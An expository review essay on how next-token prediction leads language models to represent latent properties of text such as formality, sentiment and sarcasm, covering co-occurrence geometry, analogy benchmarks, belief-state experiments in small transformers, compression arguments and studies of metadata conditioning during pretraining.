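Word2vec predicts one word from another, whereas a language model predicts the next token from everything before it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend the argument to language models. Their table has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise, and they then subtract each column's average. They show that, under certain assumptions, training leads a model to compress this table without ever building it. The final activations and the list of numbers stored for each token end up close to the table's leading factors, the equivalent of eigenvectors for a table that isn't square.

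In one small dataset, every sentence matched a property to an animal or plant, in the form "The organism that hunts in groups is ...". The largest factor separated animals from plants, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also show that, in a simplified kind of training, a model learns larger factors faster. If formality produces a large factor in ordinary text, a model should learn it early.

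The theory relies heavily on the assumption that training can set the activations for each context freely, whatever words the context contains. But long contexts almost never recur, so most columns of the real table contain a single 1. Two formal letters with different next words therefore have nothing in common in the table. A real model can group them only by using the words inside each letter, and the theory does not explain how it does so.

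### A broader test of analogies

How well word arithmetic works depends heavily on which words one tries. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) tested the same GloVe model on two sets of analogies. It scored 80.4% on the standard test but only 28.5% on their broader one, which has 99,200 questions divided equally among 40 relations.

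The standard test had made the method look better than it was. More than half of its questions about meaning, as opposed to grammar, were about countries and their capitals, which word vectors handle well. The scoring also excludes the three words in the question as answers. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) cites a finding by Linzen that accuracy drops to zero without this exclusion. For plurals, picking the word closest to the singular, without the arithmetic, gets 70% right.

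Drozd and colleagues also offer a partial defence of the vectors. A single pair of words is a noisy guide to a relation, because "queen" is also a rock band and "king" is not. They therefore used many pairs to train a classifier that recognised the right kind of answer, such as a capital city, and chose the word that best combined membership of this class with similarity to the word in the question. With word2vec's vectors, the results on the broader test were:

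| Kind of relation | Example | Arithmetic with one pair | Learning from many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical endings | strong : stronger | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| Facts about the world | Athens : Greece | 26.5% | 43.6% |
| Word formation | create : recreate | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| Dictionary relations | sofa : couch | 9.1% | 15.4% |

For word formation, learning from many pairs gave about four times as many right answers as arithmetic, though still fewer than half. The vectors therefore held information about these relations that arithmetic with one pair missed. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) directly measured how consistently the arrows of a relation point the same way, and found that the consistency was above chance but low for relations of meaning. Some of the apparent success on those relations probably came from words of one category, such as capitals, lying close together.

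None of the 40 relations is a change of style. The closest is probably the relation between a milder and a stronger word, such as "cry" and "scream", on which vectors built directly from counts never scored above 13%. These results count against the claim that every relation becomes a fixed arrow, and they make it less safe to assume that style does. The table could still contain plenty of information about style, as the blog experiment suggests.

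How often words occur together also seems to matter in language models, as the co-occurrence view would predict. In a study listed by Lee and colleagues, Merullo and others looked at two models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They found directions for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

### Negation, quotation and irony

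"He said she was wrong, but she was right" and "He said she was right, but she was wrong" take opposite stances but contain the same words. Word pairs therefore cannot distinguish them, and any score that adds up word vectors will be the same for both. A similar problem arises with a newspaper column that quotes its opponents at length to refute them, since much of its vocabulary is theirs. Negation also changes what a word contributes, as in "You never fail", but a fixed vector for "fail" stays the same.

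Irony can leave no trace in a co-occurrence table. Suppose a reviewer comments on two parts of a trip, each equally likely to have gone well or badly. Half of the reviewers are sincere and praise whatever went well, while the other half are sarcastic and praise whatever went badly. Words of praise then occur equally often with good and bad events. Every other pair of words in these reviews also occurs at the chance rate, so every PMI is zero. Yet someone who reads that the train was late and the writer was delighted can tell that the writer will also praise the cold food. The information is in combinations of four words, and a model trained to predict the next token can predict better by using it.

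Real reviewers are mostly sincere, so the real table links late trains with annoyance. That link helps a reader notice that "delighted" is odd, but it doesn't help them work out what the writer means.

These problems affect formality much less. "Furthermore" is a formal word in almost any position, and a formal sentence stays formal when negated. This may be why counts of short word sequences did so well in the style tests by Rivera Soto and colleagues. The co-occurrence view therefore explains style better than stance.

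### Simple statistics first

Defenders of the view can reply that learning starts with word pairs. Karkada and colleagues cite work by Cagnetta and Wyart, Rende and colleagues, and Favero and colleagues, who found that models learn correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated patterns. On this account, a model first learns something like the word2vec vectors and then builds its handling of context on them. The pairs would shape the overall layout of the activations, and later learning would correct it.

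The word "May" illustrates such a correction. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the word alone, its activations were out of place on the circle in every layer. After "The month of the year is", the distortion faded through successive layers. Tigges and colleagues found a similar change in GPT-2, which switched from negative to positive on "fail". In both cases the model seems to start from the words that usually appear near the word and then adjust for the context. These examples show the order of steps in a trained model, not the order in which it learned them, so they are consistent with the reply but don't prove it.

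The reply requires dropping part of the original claim. If a model has to correct the word-pair values to represent irony or a quoted opinion, the table did not already contain those concepts. Something in training must also favour the corrections, probably that a model predicts text better when it infers what the writer is doing across a whole passage.

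## The view that good prediction requires inferring how a text was produced

A writer's style and stance affect many of the words in a text, including much later ones. The words so far are therefore evidence about the style and stance, and a model that uses this evidence can give higher probabilities to the words that follow. Next-token training strengthens whatever raises those probabilities. According to this second explanation, a model trained for long enough will carry an estimate of the writer's style and stance from word to word, even without labels for them.

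The argument covers cases where word pairs fail. Someone who reads that a train was late and that the reviewer was delighted can infer sarcasm and predict that the reviewer will go on to praise the cold food. This inference depends on how the words combine, and a model can learn to make it because doing so makes later words easier to predict.

### Inferring whether a writer is formal

Suppose half of all letter writers are formal and half are casual. When they choose between "do not" and "don't", formal writers use "do not" with probability 0.8 and casual writers with probability 0.2. For any one writer, each choice is independent of the others.

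A model that ignores style gives "do not" and "don't" a probability of 1/2 each, so its loss is 1 bit whichever one the writer uses. If formal writers use "do not" 80% of the time, a model that had inferred that the writer was formal would give "do not" a probability of 0.8. Its loss would be 0.32 bits when the writer used "do not" and 2.32 bits when the writer used "don't", for an average of 0.72 bits.

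The model can infer a writer's style without being told it. If a formal writer chooses "do not" over "don't" with probability 0.8 and a casual writer does so with probability 0.2, each "do not" multiplies the odds that the writer is formal by 4. Starting from odds of 1 to 1, two uses of "do not" raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The probability that the next choice is also "do not" is then 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76. In logarithms, each "do not" adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds, and each "don't" subtracts the same amount. The model therefore only has to keep a running total, which suits a network that works largely by addition.

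The average loss per choice falls as evidence comes in. It is 1 bit for the first choice, 0.90 for the second, 0.86 for the third, 0.82 for the fourth and 0.79 for the fifth, and then approaches 0.72. Having to infer the style adds at most 1 bit to the total, however long the letter is, because the probability the model gives to the whole letter is the average of what it would give for a formal writer and for a casual one. That average is at least half the probability it would give if it knew the writer's style, and halving a probability adds 1 bit of loss. Over 100 choices, the total loss is about 73 bits instead of 100.

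So far the model has only had to learn a habit with one phrase. When many habits go together, learning something more like formality improves its predictions. Suppose the 100 choices consist of twenty different pairs ("do not" or "don't", "regarding" or "about", and so on), each of which comes up five times with the same probabilities as before. A model that keeps a separate tally for each pair has to learn each habit separately, and needs about 87 bits. A model that treats the twenty habits as signs of a single style, adding all the evidence into one total, still needs about 73, which more than doubles the saving.

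### What a predictor has to remember

This fall in loss is an example of a general result. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, show that for any process whose statistics stay the same over time, the lowest achievable loss falls or stays level as the context grows. They then trained transformers on small artificial processes, and the models' losses converged to the lowest possible loss they had calculated for each position. In one of their examples, the text comes from one of two sources, about Harry Potter or Willy Wonka, and the model has to work out which from the context. Predicting a letter by a writer with a fixed style is the same kind of problem.

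Riechers and colleagues also describe the minimum an ideal predictor must remember. It can treat two stretches of text as the same if they imply the same probabilities for everything that might follow. In the letters, "do not" and the longer series "do not, don't, do not" count as the same because both leave the odds at 4 to 1. Equal probabilities for the next token alone are not enough. After "The meeting is on", a formal and a casual writer may be equally likely to continue with "Monday", but a model that did not retain the difference between them would be worse at predicting a later choice between "do not" and "don't".

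A recurrent network, like the one that learned sentiment from Amazon reviews, has to keep an estimate of the style in its list of numbers if it is to use that estimate in later predictions. A transformer can look back at the earlier text, so in principle it could wait to estimate formality until a choice depended on it, then collect the evidence from the earlier words. The argument from prediction therefore shows that a transformer benefits from inferring the style, but only experiments can show that it keeps the estimate ready at every position. GPT-2's reliance on sentiment stored at commas suggests that transformers do some of this inference in advance.

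### The same argument in terms of compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it into a small file, using arithmetic coding. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. The sender keeps the part for the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and continues this way to the end of the text. A text to which the model gives probability p gets an interval of width p, and the sender transmits a binary number that identifies that interval. The number needs about −log₂ p bits, and at most 2 more. The receiver runs the same model and repeats the steps to recover the text.

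The length of the file is therefore the model's total loss over the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses the same equality for compression with current language models. In the letter example, a model that infers the style compresses the 100 choices to about 73 bits instead of 100. The extra bit for discovering the style is the same amount of space that an F or a C at the start of the file would take up, but the sender never has to include that letter because the receiver can infer the style too.

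Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress data unlike their training text. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mostly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4%. The standard formats did worse, with PNG compressing the images to 58.5% and FLAC compressing the speech to 30.3%. The researchers kept the model's parameters fixed and gave it only 2,048 bytes at a time, so it must have adapted to the patterns in each piece while processing it.

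These figures leave out the size of the model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. But if the model's parameters are included, the compressed file is 14 times larger than the original. A shorter code therefore indicates a better model only if there is enough text to justify the model's size. The same applies to each thing a model learns, including style.

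Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the 2017 sentiment study, is the best-known advocate of the argument. In a 2023 podcast interview (*Ilya Sutskever*), Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that next-token prediction might never surpass human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting well "means that you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation" of the token. He said that people's behaviour comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a model could deduce all of these from predicting what people write.

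Sutskever gave a more careful version in a talk at the Simons Institute, which *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* transcribes. If two files are joined and compressed together, a good enough compressor will use patterns in the first to shorten the second. The result should therefore be no longer than the two files compressed separately, and the number of bits saved measures the structure they share. For example, two letters by the same writer, with 50 choices each, take about 37 bits each when compressed separately and about 73 bits when compressed together. The 1 bit saved is the information the letters share, which is whether the writer is formal.

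Sutskever's claim about thoughts and feelings goes beyond what this calculation shows. Inferring a feeling improves prediction only to the extent that the feeling changes the words. If sincere and paid reviewers would write exactly the same reviews, next-token training cannot teach a model to tell them apart.

### Gwern's version and his doubts about it

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes the order in which a model might learn, using its prediction error in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning which words occur together, such as nautical terms in sea stories, lowers it below 3. The model's sentences start to make sense at about 2 bits.

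After that, the gains become very small. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses 1 bit on the pronoun, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence. He places genre imitation at around this stage. Later errors, such as calling someone dead ten sentences after calling them alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. People achieve about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern argued that the gap between a model and a person consists of everything the model still fails to understand, including what dinner guests are scheming to get from one another.

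He called this argument "logically impeccable" but said that it had never convinced him. It felt like a magic trick because it shows that a perfect predictor would have to understand everything, but not that anyone can train one. Learning the subtle patterns might take more text than exists, or a model might be too small or use all its capacity on surface detail. GPT-3, the OpenAI model released that year, changed his mind because it kept improving with size as forecast and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. These results answer the doubt about whether training works at all, but they are little evidence of whether a model predicts well by inferring who wrote a text and how. Testing that requires examining the model's internals.

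### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) chose processes simple enough that they could calculate what an ideal observer would infer. Each process was a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a few hidden states and produces a token at each move. The hidden state corresponds to the writer's style, except that it keeps changing. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state and update these probabilities after every token. This list of probabilities is called a belief state.

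One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. An observer's belief state is a set of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. They sum to 1, so each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points that an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear map from its 64 final activations to the ideal observer's probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure had not created the pattern.

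A second process produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, and the transformer represented them differently even though many give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between its representations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). We would expect this from the "Monday" example. The information was spread over several layers and was not fully present in the last one, which only has to produce the next token. For the same reason, a researcher who looked for style only in the last layer could miss it.

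The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and the experiment did not test how the transformer arrives at its belief states. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, using a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. An ideal observer updates its beliefs one token at a time, whereas a transformer's attention, the part of a layer that reads earlier positions, processes all the earlier tokens at once. The researchers found that attention computes how far each earlier token alone would shift the probabilities, then adds the shifts. Older tokens count for less because the hidden state may have changed since. In one version of the process, a token's influence was multiplied by 0.55 with each step back.

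Adding up shifts in probability gives the wrong answer. In the letter example, one "do not" raises the probability of a formal writer from 0.5 to 0.8. Adding 0.3 twice would give 1.1, but the correct probability is 0.94. The activations after attention did form a different fractal from the ideal one, and the second half of the layer then changed them to nearly the right shape. The transformer therefore approximates the ideal inference in a way that suits its design.

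### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

Neither experiment used anything like English. Nobody knows the true hidden variables behind real text, so we can't compare a model with an ideal observer. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) got round this by adding a known variable. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions in its activations. At each token, there was a 95% chance of keeping the same direction and a 5% chance of moving to one of its two neighbours on a ring. The steered text still looked fairly ordinary, and Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on it from scratch.

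A probe on the small model's activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%, and an ideal observer with full access to the steered Gemma model got 76.2%. The probe matched the ideal observer's full set of probabilities less closely, with an R² of 0.49. A second small model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The two models did equally well on the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the order of the ring doesn't help. This suggests that the first model had learned how the hidden variable changes as well as how to recognise it. Its average activations for the eight directions also contained a ring in the right order, somewhat like the circle of months.

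The signal was weak, at about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token (a nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms). In the letter example, each choice moves the log-odds towards the truth by 0.83 on average, so Jerpelea's signal was roughly as strong as one choice between "do not" and "don't" every eight to seventeen tokens. This similarity makes the experiment the most relevant of these to style. But it shows only that the hidden variable could be decoded, because Jerpelea did not delete the variable to see whether the predictions got worse.

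There is less evidence from large models trained on ordinary text. According to Jerpelea, Sarfati and others found that a pretrained model reading a series of random numbers tracks their average and spread, and adapts when these change. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and similar shapes in the activations of large models and calls its findings preliminary.

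### A theorem about longer passages

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that a recurrent network whose training has fully succeeded can't be nearly right about every next token and still produce passages that no person would write. A passage that drifts between formal and casual is one example.

Their proof uses tests for distinguishing a model's text from real text. In the letter example, a test might flag any two successive choices that differ, such as "do not" followed by "don't". Real letters fail this test 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), whichever style the writer has. A model that ignores style fails it 50% of the time. Cao and Vempala show how to use such a difference to improve the model, by making the flagged continuations less likely. If the test looks at k tokens and the failure rates differ by α, the average loss falls by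 at least α²/(4k). Here that is 0.18²/8, or about 0.006 bits per choice, which is much less than the 0.28 bits a model saves by fully inferring the style.

So if a somewhat larger network can't lower the loss by even this much, no test of limited size can reliably tell the model's text from real text over k tokens. Nobody has to find the tests or train the model against them, and the network's size doesn't have to grow with the length of the document.

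The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest possible loss, which real training does not guarantee. It also covers only recurrent networks, and the running time can grow exponentially with k. Some of this growth seems unavoidable, because a small test can check the prime factors of a large number, but finding them may take far too long. The theorem also concerns only what a model writes, so it does not show how the model represents style. A model that passes every test for a consistent style has to take style into account somehow, but it could do so through one variable or through thousands of separate rules.

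### Style as a nuisance

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, reach the same prediction, although they treat style as a nuisance because they want a text model's activations to match those of an image model. They point out that next-token training always pairs the beginning of a document with its own continuation. The two share the author's wording and style as well as a subject, so a model should use some of its directions to represent wording and style. Two people's captions for the same photograph share only what is in the photograph, so a network trained to give such captions similar activations should ignore the wording.

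Balestriero and LeCun prove this for a simplified relative of next-token training. They describe the step to next-token training as heuristic, so they tested it on photographs with five captions each. They trained the same small network once on pairs of captions and once on next tokens, and measured how far the photograph alone determined the activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.804 for caption pairs and 0.608 for next tokens, so next-token training kept more of what distinguishes one caption from another. Some of that is not style, because people also differ in which details of a photograph they mention.

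### Small savings, limited models and cheaper cues

By this argument, inferring the style improves prediction, but the improvement can be tiny. If a choice like "do not" comes up once in fifty words, 100 choices take 5,000 words, and the saving of 27 bits is about 0.005 bits per word. Formality affects many other choices, so its real saving is probably much larger, but a stance on one town's road closures affects only a few words in a handful of texts. Jerpelea's experiment shows that a weak signal can be enough when it appears throughout the training text, as formality does and most stances do not.

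An ideal predictor would infer everything that improves its predictions, even slightly, but the theory of ideal prediction doesn't determine what a model with limited capacity should learn first. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that for natural language a full belief state would have more dimensions than a model's activations, so the model has to compress it, and they leave open what it keeps. Even for thirty yes-or-no properties of a text, a full belief state would need a probability for each of over a billion combinations. If the properties are independent, thirty separate estimates are enough, and Jerpelea describes later work by Shai and others in which transformers trained on several independent processes kept a separate belief state for each. But formality is not independent of topic, and a limited model might do better with one estimate of "sounds like a newspaper" than with separate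 estimates of formality, topic and stance.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, offer a theory of the order in which models learn patterns. They add the model's size to that of the compressed text, as in the calculation that made Llama 2's total so large. A model of limited size should first learn the patterns that reduce this total most. Grammatical patterns come first because they recur in every sentence, followed by common facts and then rarer ones. In experiments with facts about individuals who were mentioned at very different rates, small models learned only the most frequent facts. For each model size, there was a frequency below which the model failed to learn a fact, even after thorough training. The theory doesn't cover style, but by the same reasoning a model should learn formality early and stances on obscure subjects late or never.

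Simpler cues are a more serious problem for the view. In the letter example, a model could assume that the writer will probably repeat the last choice. This saves 9.5 bits over 100 choices, about a third of what full inference saves. Using the last two choices saves 14 bits, or about half. Gwern remarks that "neural nets are lazy", meaning that they learn memorised fragments and superficial patterns first. The 2017 network seems to have relied on a cue like this, since adding "Wonderful" to the end of a sentence was enough to make it misjudge the sentiment. However, giving recent words extra weight is reasonable when the hidden state can change, as the sentiment of a review often does.

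A model that copies the last choice still has 17 bits to gain from a better cue, and it can also still benefit from pooling different habits. But the remaining gain is smaller than one would first expect from the argument, and it shrinks further with each additional cue in the text. The easiest cue to use is one that gives the style or stance directly, such as a byline, a star rating or the name of a forum, because it leaves the model much less to infer.

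## The view that the text contained labels after all

A sceptic can reply that the puzzle rests on a false premise, because training text is full of labels. Reviewers write "five stars" in their reviews. Newspapers print "Opinion" above a column, and reporters put an R or a D after an American politician's name. Critics quote a passage and call it ironic or ornate, and parodists say they are writing in the style of Hemingway. These labels pair examples of a concept with its name, much as a spreadsheet of labelled emails does, although nobody prepared them for a language model.

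One such mark is easy to count: the "/s" that Reddit users often put at the end of a sarcastic comment. In *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017) collected 533 million comments and found the mark on 1.34 million of them (0.25%), which gave them about ten times as many sarcastic examples as any earlier collection. They also read 500 unmarked comments and judged 2% of them sarcastic, so the collection probably contains about eight times as much unmarked sarcasm as marked. The ratio is likely to be higher for all of Reddit, because the researchers kept only comments by people who had already used the mark.

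### Document labels, passing mentions and later training

The sceptic's examples are all occasional mentions. A developer could instead attach a label to every document before training, such as its web address or a tag for its topic. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) notes that developers usually discard this kind of metadata, but *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model whose training examples each began with a readable line giving the type of content, language, domain and source. For that model, the premise that nobody labelled the concepts is partly false, although the listed properties don't include formality or stance.

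Mentions leave most documents unlabelled, and their effect also depends on where they appear. An "Opinion" heading comes before the text, so it partly replaces inference from the text itself. A "/s" comes after the comment, and a model can predict it well only by inferring that the comment was sarcastic. Training to predict the "/s" therefore further encourages that inference.

Developers also add labels after pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text. They train chat models on instructions such as "make this more polite" and on people's ratings of answers, which partly reflect tone. According to *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), work on alignment and control is confined to the last 1% of training tokens or to adjustments made while the model is in use. This later training may well affect how a chat model responds to a request for a style. It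 can't explain why GPT-2 and Pythia represent sentiment, because neither model went through it.

### What would decide the matter

The cleanest test is to train identical models on two versions of the same text, one with the labels and one without. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes this design for grammar, where researchers delete every sentence containing a given construction and check whether the model can still handle it. *Under the Influence* (2026) reviews several such studies. In one, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" and found that transformers still learned the construction, apparently from related ones. However, in a study that used made-up words, models learned only from direct examples, so the filters in the earlier studies may have missed some direct examples.

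Deleting every label for a style would be much harder than adding labels, because people describe styles in so many ways. If models learn concepts from labels, a model trained with more labels should represent those concepts better.

The earlier example of formal and casual letters suggests that this may be wrong. Inferring the style cut the loss from 100 bits per letter to about 73. Suppose one letter in 400 opens with the word "formal" or "casual", which is the rate of "/s" on Reddit. A model that used only this word would save 28 bits on that one letter, or 0.07 bits per letter on average. Inferring the style saves 27 bits on every letter, so training favours inference nearly 400 times as strongly. Once the model can infer the style, the opening word still saves about 1 bit where it appears, because it indicates the style from the start, so there is still a small incentive to learn what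 the word means.

If every letter opened with the word, a model could get down to 72 bits by reading it, and inferring the style would save no more bits.

### Hidden choices in an artificial grammar

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) uses invented languages to test the effect of adding labels. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. In each of five steps, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so the finished sentence has between 32 and 243 tokens. Each step has two alternative sets of rules, and the choice between them holds for the whole sentence. For example, the last step might turn X into "ab" under one set and "ba" under the other. The five choices give 32 possible grammars and, like a writer's style, affect the whole text without being stated in it.

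The researchers trained small transformers on four versions of these sentences, with labels for none, one, three or all five of the choices. In the versions with labels, half the training sentences began with the labels and the other half had blank tokens in their place. In the version without labels, every sentence began with blank tokens. The loss covered only the sentence itself, so no model had to predict a label.

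They then removed the labels and trained probes to read the five choices from the models' activations. The probes did worse on the models trained with labels than on the model trained without them. After five tokens, they were close to chance on the models trained with three or five labels, but could already read the choices to some extent from the model trained without labels. After 50 or 100 tokens, most of the gap had disappeared.

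In a separate test, each model received the start of a sentence and had to finish it. The table shows the share of finished sentences that were grammatical:

| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

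Given five tokens, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. Given ten tokens, the model trained with three labels did slightly better than the one trained with none. The grammar check accepted either set of rules at every step, so it did not test whether a model kept to the choices made in the prompt. The evidence about the hidden choices comes from the probes.

### Why labels made inference worse

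Higuchi and colleagues explain the result by splitting the prediction into two parts. If x is the prompt, y the continuation and j the five hidden choices, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, j) p(j | x)

where the sum runs over all 32 combinations. The second factor, p(j | x), is the inference of the hidden choices from the prompt. The first factor is the prediction one would make if one knew them. When a training sentence comes with its labels, j is given, so the sentence trains the model only on the first factor. Castillo and colleagues give the same argument for a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. If the model is told the source, it doesn't have to work it out from the text.

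This also explains why longer prompts help. A long prompt contains enough evidence for even a model that is poor at inference to identify the choices. The model can then benefit from having learned the first factor well.

It is harder to explain why all four versions had almost exactly the same next-token loss when tested without labels. At position 5, for example, the loss was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the one trained with five. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that worse inference and better prediction from known choices cancel out. But two models that predict equally well at every position should also write about equally well, and their scores were 0.81 and 0.00. Small errors can build up as a model continues its own text, but they probably don't account for the whole gap.

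Like the experiments by Shai and colleagues, this one shows that a transformer can learn hidden properties of its text without labels. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) takes this further by drawing each training sequence from a new synthetic language that is never named.

The grammar experiment is less informative about how much labels matter in English. Half of the sentences had labels, compared with one in 400 of the Reddit comments. The labels also specified the rules exactly, whereas "formal" is a loose description that people apply inconsistently. Most importantly, the labels never appeared within a sentence, but English uses the same words to label texts and to talk about them. The synthetic data had nothing like a critic discussing what makes a passage formal.

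### Web addresses in front of real text

Researchers have run similar experiments on real web pages, usually to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and used ordinary text for the rest. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. The tests were mostly questions about facts and common sense, so they measured style only indirectly, if at all.

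The researchers also tried other kinds of label:

| Placed before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7 |
| Name of the website | 56.7 |
| A random string for each website | 56.7 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A short topic written by another model | 56.6 |

A random string such as "7dsjuj3a" worked as well as the real website name. The benefit therefore came from marking which documents belonged together, rather than from the meaning of the label. When Gao and colleagues kept the website names throughout training and then tested the model without them, the score fell to 50.3, well below the standard model's. Higuchi and colleagues similarly found that a model trained with labels came to depend on them.

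Fan and colleagues compared several kinds of metadata on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Only full web addresses sped up training. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on all 100 billion. Topic tags, format tags and educational quality scores made no clear difference. The web addresses improved scores only when the prompt included five worked examples (47.8 against 46.7 for the standard model). Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. The researchers connect this to the finding that labels help only with longer prompts. They also failed to reproduce the benefit from the training schedule used by Gao and colleagues, possibly because the two studies used different data, models and tests.

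A follow-up study soon contradicted the claim that only web addresses help. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) replaced the rough quality scores with ones at least ten times finer, and training with these on 60 billion tokens also matched standard training on 100 billion. Detailed descriptions of topic and format helped somewhat less. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about the source of news text.

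The follow-up also included a test of style. The researchers trained probes to identify which of 13 writers had written an article in the *Guardian*. In a middle layer, the probes did best on models trained with web addresses or detailed topic descriptions, and worst on the standard model. This might seem to contradict the grammar experiment, but the probes read the activations after up to 100 tokens, by which point the gap in that experiment had also mostly closed. The researchers also describe the task as fairly easy, with perfect accuracy in the later layers. The labels seem to have made style clearer in the middle of the network, and it was already there without them. (The writers probably also covered different subjects, so some of the accuracy may come from topic.)

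In the same study, the researchers put the same five blank tokens before every document. These tokens contained no information, but the model still gained part of the benefit of real metadata. Its attention to them differed between high-quality and low-quality documents, so it had learned to tell the two apart by itself.

### How a style gets its name

In the experiment with random strings, the model learned which documents belonged together, but nobody could have asked it for Wikipedia's style by name. A user who types "make this more formal" relies on a connection between the word "formal" and the style. A model can learn the style by inferring how texts came about, but that does not explain how it connects the style to the word. The sceptic's argument that the text contained labels is much stronger for this connection than for the style itself.

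One result from Gao and colleagues suggests that mentions in ordinary text can teach a model to associate a website's name with a kind of writing. They had models write text after the prompt "en.wikipedia.org" and measured how toxic it was. The prompt reduced toxicity in the model trained with website names and, to a lesser extent, in the standard model, whose training documents nobody had systematically labelled. The standard model had presumably learned the association from pages that mention or link to Wikipedia.

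Translation provides more direct evidence, with the names of languages as labels instead of words like "formal". In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the training data of PaLM, a large Google model that nobody had deliberately trained to translate. They found translated sentences in 0.34% of its documents and document fragments, sometimes with a label such as "French:" or "Français:". They then asked PaLM to translate from English into 44 languages. PaLM answered in the right language 69% of the time when the prompt used the language's English name, and 97% of the time when it used the language's own name for itself. Translation quality also rose, from 31 to 45 on a 100-point scale. With five example translations in the prompt, quality was 50 with either name, so PaLM could write the languages well enough, and the choice of name mattered only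 when the prompt had no examples.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports the kind of deletion experiment that would settle the question for style. Shao, Tang and colleagues trained models from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish, with and without the 2% of documents that mixed two languages. Removing these documents lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8, made answering questions across languages about 10% worse, and changed scores for understanding and reasoning by at most 4%. Putting back only the documents with matching translations, about 0.3% of the text, raised the translation score to 20.2, while putting back only those that merely switched between languages raised it to 12.4.

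The models learned each language without mixed documents but needed a few explicit pairings to connect the two well. By analogy, a model could learn formal writing from formal texts and learn the word "formal" from a few passages that use it next to an example. The analogy is imperfect because translation requires thousands of connections between words, while asking for a formal style requires only a few.

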